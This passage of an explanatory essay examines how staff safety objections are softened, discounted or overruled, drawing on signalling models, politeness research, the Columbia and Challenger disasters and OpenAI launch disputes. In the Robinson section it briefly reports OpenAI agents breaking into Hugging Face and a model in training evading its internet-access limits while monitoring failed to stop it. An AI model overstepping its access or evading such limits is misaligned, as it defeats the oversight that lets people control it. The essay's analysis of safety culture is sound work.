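With more than two words, the same reasoning makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. The extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b for N ranges, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1. So the number of messages a leader can tell apart is at most the largest N for which

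2N(N − 1)b < 1

If b is 0.01, the employee can convey at most seven distinct messages. The maximum falls to three at 0.05, two at 0.1 and one at 0.25. With only one message, the leader learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the employee says. Yet even at 0.25, the two agree about a great deal, including that a severity of 0.9 calls for far more caution than a severity of 0.1.

The ranges widen towards the top of the scale, so the leader is least well informed about the most serious problems. Even so, when b is 0.1, having two words rather than none cuts the leader's average loss by 63%. But the formula gives only the maximum number of words. If the leader has stopped listening and the employee has stopped trying, they can stay stuck with one meaningless message however close their aims are.

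For a product lead who wants less caution than the executive, with the same gap of 0.1, the border moves up to 0.7, and "minor concerns" covers everything below it.

Plain speaking would correct a polite employee's understatement of the danger, but this kind of loss needs a different remedy. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the employee is tempted to overstate the danger, and the leader learns to discount the warnings. An executive who believes that safety staff always want more time will discount even "do not launch". Evidence that the executive can check helps more than stronger words. An engineer who brings the logs of the password tests doesn't depend on being believed, so the model's limit no longer applies.

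### What "possibly" means

In the launch example, the executive took "some concerns" to mean whatever staff usually meant by it. Real listeners also consider why a speaker chose a mild word. If the engineer says the agent will "possibly" misuse a password in a customer's system, the executive may think the engineer is unsure, or that the engineer expects it to happen and is being tactful.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" soon suffer from insomnia and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor believed, then said whether the doctor had been unsure or tactful.

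Only 17% of people thought the doctor said "possibly" out of tact when the condition was insomnia, compared with 60% when it was deafness. Those who took the word as tact about deafness put the doctor's real estimate at 74% on average, against 55% for those who took it as doubt. The 295 people who heard doubt in both cases gave almost the same estimate for each condition.

This suggests that listeners more often hear a serious warning in mild words when the news is grave, which is encouraging for anyone who has to warn politely. In *Communicating likelihood and managing face*, the same researchers found the effect outside medicine too, with people taking "possibly" and "probably" to mean higher odds when the speaker was criticising or imposing on someone. But their participants had no launch date to protect, while an executive who wants to go ahead has a reason to take "possibly" literally.

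Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, found that people asked to be polite conveyed a different level of risk from people asked to be informative. That left open whether speakers understate the odds out of politeness when nobody has asked them to be polite. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, therefore told 132 Americans that there was a 50% chance that a friend's newly bought used car would break down, or that a friend's shares would lose their value. Participants chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and only afterwards gave their motive.

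In about 42% of the answers, the motive was to be tactful or to avoid blame for being wrong. Of these answers, 41% used a phrase for less than even odds, compared with 10% among people who said they had only wanted to convey the probability. Compared with that group, tactful speakers conveyed odds about 7 percentage points lower, and speakers protecting themselves about 12 points lower. The participants were imagining a chat with a friend who had no power over them, so an employee facing a chief executive might well understate the odds even more.

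### Can listeners correct for politeness?

Adding ten points to every risk that polite staff mention would give a leader the right figure only if everyone softened by the same amount, and in Sirota and Juanchich's study they didn't. Just over half of the answers came from people who meant only to inform, so the correction would make their estimates too high. About a third of the answers from tactful and self-protecting speakers overstated the risk, some because the speaker feared blame for missing a danger.

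It is also hard to tell who is softening. Sirota and Juanchich compared their results with earlier studies of listeners, who had mostly assumed that speakers were protecting themselves. Speakers more often said they wanted to inform, and they reported being tactful more often than listeners had assumed. Part of the difference may be that the speakers in the listener studies were experts, while those in Sirota and Juanchich's study were not. People may also flatter themselves about their motives.

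Even a leader who knows everyone's habits perfectly can't always recover what a softened objection meant. A leader can correct for a colleague who always says "I'd rather wait" and always means "stop", because each phrase still matches one opinion. But if the colleague uses "some concerns" for both a fatal flaw and a missing footnote, the leader can't tell from the words which one is meant. The executive in the invented example knew the exact rates and still couldn't get past 7% without asking.

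A manager who has worked with an engineer for five years may recognise "I'm a little uneasy" as an alarm, but a product lead's written summary usually leaves out who said it and how. Its readers then don't know whom to ask what the objection meant. OpenAI's testers once described a model as "slightly off", which could be a minor complaint or an urgent plea, depending on the tester.

### Columbia's last flight

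Investigators rarely find out both what an engineer thought and what the engineer sent, but they did in the case of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 81 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. According to the accident board's account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't see what damage it had done. The head of the group that studied launch film asked a manager to have the US military photograph the shuttle in orbit.

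By 21 January a Debris Assessment Team was working out how bad the damage might be, and all its members wanted better images. One request went up by telephone through a contractor's manager. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed another to an engineering manager. He wrote that without better images the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

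The requests lost force on the way up. The manager who took the telephone request told the Defense Department that he was only gathering information. According to the accident board's report for NASA (2003), programme managers saw Rocha's request as something engineers would like rather than a critical need, partly because he had sent it through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and on 22 January NASA told the military to stop, about 90 minutes after asking it to prepare. Ham later said publicly that she hadn't known the Debris Assessment Team wanted images, but the board noted that she had never asked the team. If her account is right, she turned down a request for pictures without hearing the objection behind it.

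When Rocha learned of the refusal, he wrote an email calling it the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" answer. He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and cited NASA's own posters, which told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, later explaining that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The emails he did send that day were milder and contained questions about the analysis and details of the cancellation. Comparing them with the unsent email shows that he softened his objection.

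The team also faced a circular demand, because managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory" need, and the engineers couldn't show how likely a disaster was without the pictures. They had two of the five parts of a full warning, the severity and the request. The next day they discussed adding a slide about the pictures to their presentation, but dropped the idea.

They presented their analysis on 24 January to a room so full that people stood in the hallway. It relied on Crater, a computer model that estimates how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater had predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, since the model had overestimated damage in tests and took no account of the tiles' tougher bottom layer. But those tests had used pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The team put the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times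 as large. (The board later reduced this to 400 times.)

That comparison was the most important fact on the slide about Crater, but it came in the last line. The title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a hurried manager could easily take as good news about the wing. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose critique the board printed, suggested "Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more accurate title. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, with meanings ranging from barely detectable to "everyone dies".

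The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after it began, Don McCormack, the manager who had received it, gave Ham's team a three-minute version without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and McCormack replied, "Right". A moment later he said that an entire tile might be missing. Ham asked whether that was "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair for after landing, and he again said, "Right". Both questions invited a yes, and his answers removed the last of the uncertainty. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

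Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA centre, worked after hours to simulate landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but sent the worst ones only to his own managers and a few selected engineers.

Politeness and summarising only partly explain the disaster. The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Rocha told his managers this on 26 January, after talking to the Boeing analysts, and his colleagues agreed the next day. Most of them still wanted the pictures. Ham never fully learned how little the engineers knew, though they weren't hiding a belief that the crew would die. A blunter email might also have changed nothing, because Ham had already told her team on 21 January that "there is not much we can do about it". On 1 February Columbia broke apart on its way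 back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

A number is harder to soften than the word "significant", but people at different levels of an organisation may not have the same number in mind. The physicist Richard Feynman found this at NASA 17 years before Columbia's last flight, while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

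NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure for the main engines alone, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman found that engineers and managers gave different estimates when asked. He didn't establish what the engineers had told their managers before, so his finding doesn't show that their figure shrank as it rose through the hierarchy. The managers may have based their estimate on something else. A 1985 NASA document argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

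NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been roughly one in a million.

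## How do leaders hear an objection and go ahead anyway?

Suppose the engineer's five-sentence warning about the password reaches the executive word for word. The executive can still launch, and may be right to. Holding a launch makes sense when

p × H × f > D

where p is the chance of harm, H is what the harm would cost, f is the share of it that a delay would prevent, and D is the cost of the delay. Say the agent has a one-in-five chance of deleting a customer's records, the damage would come to $10 million, and waiting two weeks would cost the company $1 million. If the engineers could remove 90% of the danger in those two weeks, the delay is worth $1.8 million and the executive should wait. If they could remove only 30%, it is worth $600,000, and the executive should launch or look for a better remedy, even though the engineer told the truth and everyone understood it.

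Few leaders write out a sum like this. Instead they give reasons, and most of the common ones are claims, true or false, about one of the four quantities.

### The date and the competitor

A leader who says "We can't move the date" is claiming that D is very large. Sometimes it is, as when a Mars probe misses its launch window and has to wait about 26 months for the next one. But a software company has usually picked its own launch date and can change it, though it will face some embarrassment and lose some sales. The reason fails when people in the meeting assume the date is fixed, because then nobody works out how much harm a two-week delay would do. Even a leader who can't move the date may be able to release the agent to fewer customers or cut off its access to passwords.

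Money and effort already spent should not count towards D, since the company can't get them back by launching, but people count them anyway. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division to fund, then saw how it had performed and divided a further $20 million. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the division chosen earlier between $8 million and $10 million.

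The students who gave $13 million had made the original decision themselves, and students who inherited the same poor results gave less. More money might have been a sensible response to a struggling division, but that doesn't explain why the two groups gave different amounts. An executive who approved an agent project a year ago and defended it to the board is in the same position as the students who gave $13 million.

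Another argument against delay is that if the company waits, someone less careful will get there first. This justifies a launch only if the delay would change who leads, the rival is more dangerous, and the company would use its lead to do something safer. Two weeks of extra tests will seldom change who leads. Bengio has also pointed out that the American companies can't all be the most careful one.

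A joint slowdown would answer the argument, because the rival would be waiting too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July asking the government for rules to slow AI development. In September, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's proposal that the companies slow down together. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that despite this, the pace inside the company stayed frantic and OpenAI kept training and releasing the models it was warning about.

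A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down, but thinks slowing alone is useless, would behave this way until the others agreed, so the behavior isn't necessarily hypocritical. The others may not agree. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But if the company waits for competitors to agree, an employee who objects to next week's launch has to wait too, and no one in the launch meeting can deliver that agreement.

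### Fixing it after release

A leader may argue that problems can wait until customers find them. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. There is a good case for it, because millions of users will try things that no test team thought of, and a company that released nothing until it was perfect would learn slowly and release very little. A leader who makes this argument is claiming that H in the sum is small, because the company will spot the damage early and can undo it.

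Robinson, who had worked under this reasoning for three and a half years, attacks it in his October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he tells NPR that the method "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots". But he argues that a company working by trial and error will necessarily make errors, and that these get worse as the systems get more powerful.

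If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, a company has a 46% chance of at least one in 12 launches and a 92% chance in 50. Whether the expected damage grows with each new model depends on whether fixes keep up with capabilities. Suppose that with each model, the company halves the chance of a serious failure, from 8% to 4% to 2%, while the worst damage triples, from $10 million to $30 million to $90 million. Staff would see their safety record improve with each model, but the expected damage would rise from $0.8 million to $1.2 million to $1.8 million.

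Robinson also thinks some failures would leave nobody able to fix them. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, his essay cites a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that a rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that is possible, Robinson argues, companies can't rely on correcting mistakes afterwards. They need "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

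Robinson cites two incidents that OpenAI disclosed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, the company improved its security. Later, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson adds that Anthropic has also admitted switching off some of its safeguards by mistake, through wrong settings. He blames the pace of work more than any one company.

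Robinson proposes copying nuclear power and airlines, which design their systems so that one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. He would also hold off on much more capable models until there is a science of making them behave well when unobserved. The comparison is imperfect because, as Tom's Hardware notes, those industries learned their methods by trial and error, from disasters that killed thousands of people. But this helps Robinson's case as much as it hurts it, because engineers survived to learn from those disasters, and might not survive one caused by AI.

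According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it is working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI had that same week shelved the launch of Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests, which supports its claim that it holds models back when it needs to. The claim about managing and securing models is harder to reconcile with a model that got past its internet limits after the company had tightened security.

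According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible. So his essay doesn't show that anyone overruled him on a launch, and some of what he believed may never have reached anyone who could have acted on it.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

Leaders also say that the objector hasn't proved the danger. Investigators of the Challenger disaster documented how this argument can sway a group of competent people in one evening.

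NASA planned to launch the shuttle from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986, and forecasters expected the temperature overnight to fall to about 18°F (−8°C). Each of the two booster rockets was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against burning gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had stated the danger plainly six months earlier, when he wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe "of the highest order - loss of human life".

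At 8.45 on the evening before the launch, Thiokol in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall centre in Alabama, which ran the booster project. Thiokol's engineers had persuaded Lund, and he recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. On that launch, hot gas had leaked past a seal and left black soot.

NASA's managers challenged the data that Thiokol, the contractor, had used to recommend against launching. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link between leaks and cold. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he wouldn't launch against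 the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch of the joint. They stopped when it was clear that they were not persuading anyone. The senior manager present, Jerry Mason, said that a management decision was needed and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to launch without asking the engineers to vote.

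When the call resumed, Thiokol's managers said the evidence on the effects of cold was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody in Utah spoke. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah did. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

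Contractors normally had to convince NASA that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that this one was unsafe. Lund said much the same, adding that they had looked for a way to prove the boosters wouldn't work and couldn't find one. The evidence remained inconclusive all evening, which would have stopped the launch under the normal rule but allowed it under the reversed one.

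How much proof a leader should ask for depends on the cost of a delay and the harm it would prevent. In the password example, where a $1 million delay would remove 90% of a $10 million danger, the executive should wait if the chance of harm is above about 11%. A leader who insists on 95% certainty is acting as though the delay would cost almost as much as the accident. That can be reasonable when someone objects to a routine act with a long safe record, such as a flight at 70°F. But no shuttle had launched in weather nearly as cold as Thiokol was asked to approve, and waiting for a warmer afternoon would have done little harm.

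The proof was also closer than anyone in the teleconference realised. They discussed the flights on which seals had been damaged, and those alone show no clear pattern. The investigators later added the flights without damage. Of 20 launches with the joints at 66°F or warmer, 3 had damaged seals, while all 4 of the colder launches did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 4 coldest of 24 launches would all be among the 7 with damage is

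(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300.

Edward Tufte, who also criticized the Columbia slides, has argued that a chart of every launch would have changed the decision to launch Challenger. Boisjoly and others replied in 2002 that the engineers didn't have the temperatures for all the flights, and that Boisjoly had been asking for better data for months. Either way, the people who could have ordered the analysis were demanding its result by midnight.

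Thiokol's managers and the NASA managers on the call overruled the engineers. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the more senior officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching in writing, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

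### When nothing has gone wrong yet

According to *Power to Explore*, the official history of the Marshall centre, the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed either to tell senior officials or to act quickly. That verdict is similar to the easy explanation that bad managers gambled with other people's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded, more uncomfortably, that the managers had followed the rules and had also spent five years redefining what counted as normal.

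The joint's designers never meant hot gas to touch the O-rings. In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, gas eroded one of them. Engineers treated this as a problem and ran tests, which showed that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal. They then classed the erosion as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. Vaughan found the same sequence repeated: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review, a decision to accept the risk and another launch. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next. By 1985, gas had burned through one primary ring and damaged its backup, and reviewers accepted that too. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

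One of these reviews relied on NASA's claim that an O-ring that had eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack.

Twenty-four successful flights are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 50 on each flight, NASA would still have had a 62% chance of getting through all 24. At 1 in 10, it would have had an 8% chance. Managers couldn't tell from the record whether the risk was tiny or NASA had been lucky.

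Vaughan's account doesn't fit everyone involved. Boisjoly had plainly not come to see burned seals as normal, and by the summer of 1985 Thiokol had people working on a better joint. But flying in the meantime had become normal. The same can happen with an AI agent. A team might make an exception to launch one that misused a password in 4 of 60 test runs, with a note promising a fix. Six months pass without a complaint. The next model does it in 7 of 100 runs, and the report describes this as "in line with the previous release", which is true. Such an exception is defensible when engineers understand why the fault occurs and how far they are from real damage, but they don't learn either from six months without a complaint.

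### Only a feeling

A leader faces a harder choice when the test results are good but a tester is uneasy. Unlike the unease, the tests can be repeated. Many uneasy feelings have unrelated causes, such as poor sleep, and if any of them could stop a launch, every employee would have a veto. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a tester may notice something they missed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it should be trusted only when the expert works in a setting with stable patterns and has had long practice there with prompt feedback. By that standard, a tester who has tried a dozen chatbots and watched how users responded to each deserves a hearing when the thirteenth seems odd. Nobody has had practice judging whether a model will escape human control, so the tester's hunch about that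 deserves less weight, and so does a leader's confidence that it won't.

Leaders may be poorly placed to tell which kind of feeling they are hearing. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), by Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick, reports four experiments on how people use advice. Experiments of this kind usually measure it as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

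An executive who puts the risk at 5%, hears 25% from the engineer and settles on 9% has moved a fifth of the way towards the engineer's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.2. Tost and colleagues found that the more powerful people felt, the less they used advice. People who felt little power, or an ordinary amount, gave more weight to experts than to novices, while those who felt powerful discounted both about equally. The powerful participants were more confident and felt in competition with the adviser. When the researchers encouraged them to feel that they and the adviser were cooperating, they again gave experts more weight than novices.

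The participants were volunteers made to feel powerful for an hour, whereas real executives have learned things in their careers that might justify some of their confidence. But that experience makes it hard to defend the failure to separate experts from novices, which would lead an executive to give an objection from the engineer who ran the tests the same weight as one from a nervous colleague in marketing.

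### Another team has it

On the night before the Challenger launch, McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida after the teleconference ended. He raised the cold seals, ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. They told him that these were not his problem and that they would pass on his concerns "in an advisory capacity". They then telephoned a more senior official and discussed the ice and the ships, but not the seals. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald learned only at the launch that the engineers' concerns had gone no further.

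William Lucas, the head of the Marshall centre, knew about the objections before lift-off and did not tell the officials in charge of the launch. He told the commission that the "reporting chain" did not require him to, the Los Angeles Times reported that February in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

Handing a problem to specialists is often right, since a chief executive shouldn't personally check every password store. It works if the specialists receive the whole objection, have the authority to stop the launch and must answer before it happens. Otherwise the objection gets passed on without anyone taking responsibility for it. The safety team assumes that the security team is dealing with the password fault, the security team has logged it for the next quarter, and the executive remembers hearing that somebody was working on it. Everyone believes that someone else is already reducing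 the danger, so delaying the launch seems to add nothing.

Putting all the teams in one room helps less than one would expect. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. They wrote the profiles so that one candidate was clearly the best. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only a few of the candidate's good points, though the four together had the full profile. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate. The members could have pooled what they knew, but they mostly talked about what they had all read.

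Part of the reason is simple probability. If each of n people who know a fact has a chance q of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of the six people in a launch meeting has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that everyone knows has an 88% chance of coming up, while one that only the engineer knows has a 30% chance. Other members can also confirm a shared fact once somebody raises it, which makes it sound more reliable, but nobody else can confirm the engineer's. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with divided information were far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. An executive may therefore leave a meeting sincerely believing that the teams discussed the issue fully.

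### How a conclusion finds its reasons

An executive can go through most of these justifications in a single meeting. When the engineer shows that the date could move, the executive brings up a competitor. When someone points out that the competitor is months behind, the executive says that the tests were good. Each reply might be right, but an executive who keeps changing the reasons without reconsidering the decision probably made the decision first.

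The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how people reason towards a conclusion they want in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people can believe what they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories and the evidence for that case, and the search feels like weighing the facts even though it is biased towards the conclusion they want.

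In one of her experiments, students read an article that linked caffeine to a serious disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who were in no danger, heavy and light coffee drinkers did not differ in this way. When the article described the disease as mild, the women's extra doubt disappeared, which suggests that it came from the threat and not from knowing more about coffee.

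Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people question unwelcome results more than welcome ones. They gave students a strip of paper to dip in saliva, supposedly to test for an enzyme deficiency. Students who believed their result was bad news waited longer before accepting it as final and were more likely to repeat the test. A leader who asks for a second set of runs after a bad result but accepts a good one immediately is doing the same. Any single request for more data would look like ordinary care, so it helps to check whether the leader ever asks for a second opinion on good news. Bengio's admission about his own years of research is a rare first-hand account of this bias.

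In Kunda's account, people usually give up a conclusion they want to reach if they can't make a respectable case for it from the evidence. But leaders can nearly always make such a case for going ahead, given the evidence about a new model's dangers.

### A fair hearing that changes nothing

None of this requires a leader to silence anyone. An objector who has had a full hearing may go away satisfied, whatever happens next.

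In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how the chance to give an opinion affects people's sense of fairness. An experimenter set each of 179 students a target for a task. Some students could give their views on the target before the experimenter decided, some could give them only after the target was final, and a third group had no say. The researchers also varied whether the students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none. The students then rated how fair the process had been.

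Students who spoke before the decision rated it fairest, but those who spoke afterward, when they could no longer change it, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Relevant information also raised the ratings. The researchers then tested whether speaking had this effect because it gave students a sense of control, and found that this explained only part of it. People evidently value being heard for its own sake. Lind and Tom Tyler's explanation is that when someone in authority listens, people take it as a sign that they are respected members of the group.

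Later research had similar results. In two studies reported in *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), researchers promised participants different amounts of influence over the appraisal of their own written work, then had them help appraise it. The more participants valued the chance to have a say, the fairer they thought the process and its outcome were. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 data sets in 1996 and found that a fair process matters most to people when the decision goes against them.

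In a well-run launch meeting, the executive invites the engineer's objection, listens for ten minutes without interrupting, asks two good questions and repeats the main point accurately. The executive then explains why the launch will go ahead and thanks the engineer for raising the concern. A considerate manager should do all of this, and it gives the engineer a hearing and relevant information, the two things that made Lind's students feel fairly treated. The engineer goes back to work. Worried colleagues hear that the matter came up and that leadership took it seriously, and the notes record a discussion in case anyone asks later. People can now treat the objection as dealt with, even though the agent can still use the password.

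The executive may not have planned it that way, and may have felt more open-minded than usual. But a meeting like this one would be a real decision only if something the engineer could say would stop the launch. Lind's students in the second group knew that nothing they said would change the target, because the experimenter had already announced it. Employees usually have to guess whether an objection could still change the decision.

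The experiment measured students' feelings of fairness about a harmless target they would soon forget. It did not test whether a hearing stops people from taking a complaint further. A polite hearing may not placate someone who thinks a product could kill people, just as it did not placate McDonald. In the 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues found that having a say could even leave people more resentful than having none, if they had reason to think the result unjust. A leader can probably hear and overrule an employee only a few times before losing that employee's goodwill.

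### The warnings that came to nothing

Much of this looks unfair to an executive. At the invented company with 2,000 planned launches, staff objected strongly or mildly to 869, and only 90 of those had a serious problem. A leader who overruled every objection would have been right about nine times in ten.

A reporter investigating the same company would look at the 100 launches that went wrong and find that staff had spoken up before 90 of them. Both "employees warned executives before nine in ten disasters" and "nine in ten warnings were false alarms" would be accurate descriptions of the same files.

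Delaying a new model can also do harm that no reporter will investigate, because customers keep using the old one, which may have weaker safeguards. Some objections contradict each other, so the leader has to overrule one of them. For example, a security researcher may warn that releasing a model will help hackers, while a colleague warns that withholding it will leave hospitals unable to find the security holes in their own software.

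People who know how things turned out are poor judges of a decision to go ahead despite an objection. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told the outcome of a historical event think it was more predictable than people who aren't told, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has changed their view. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants whether a city should pay to guard against a possible flood, and about a quarter said it should. Others were told that the city had not paid and that the flood had come. More than half of them found the city negligent, though they had been instructed to do so only if the risk had justified the cost beforehand.

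A fair judge of an executive's decision would ignore the outcome and consider what the executive knew, what harm a delay would have done and what the executive asked the objector. The managers who overruled Thiokol before the Challenger launch still made a bad decision by that test, because they had a written recommendation against launching from the people who built the boosters and could have waited for a warmer day.

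The count of false alarms may be too high, because a launch that ends well wasn't necessarily safe. Anyone who had warned about the O-rings before one of the 24 shuttle flights that preceded the Challenger disaster would have been counted as wrong, even though every booster had the same faulty joint.

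## What became of staff warnings about OpenAI's products?

Outsiders know about a few cases in which OpenAI staff objected to a launch, mostly because employees talked to reporters or because a decision turned out badly. Nobody outside the company has a full record of which launches drew objections. This section covers four cases from 2024 to 2026.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o, which it planned to put into ChatGPT in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that leaders had set the launch date and some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers squeezed the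 work into a single week although employees complained.

One of the three complained to the *Post* that OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The speaker made these blunt remarks anonymously to a reporter after the launch, so they don't show how employees had worded their complaints beforehand, or which leader heard them.

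The complaints were about the testing, not the model, which staff expected to pass. The *Post* doesn't describe anyone asking OpenAI to cancel the launch.

At least one warning about the schedule did reach senior leaders. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said he realised in April that time would be tight and talked to leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

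This plan was sensible because leaders could have rejected the newer version without missing their launch date. But it depended on any alarming result appearing within one week. The representative thought a week was enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. The company promised to allow more time in future.

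GPT-4o launched in May as planned. Under the framework, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place. It published the scores in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) in August, about three months after people started using the model.

Jan Leike resigned days after the launch. He and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on preventing far more advanced AI from threatening humanity's existence. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI moved the team's remaining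 members to other parts of the company.

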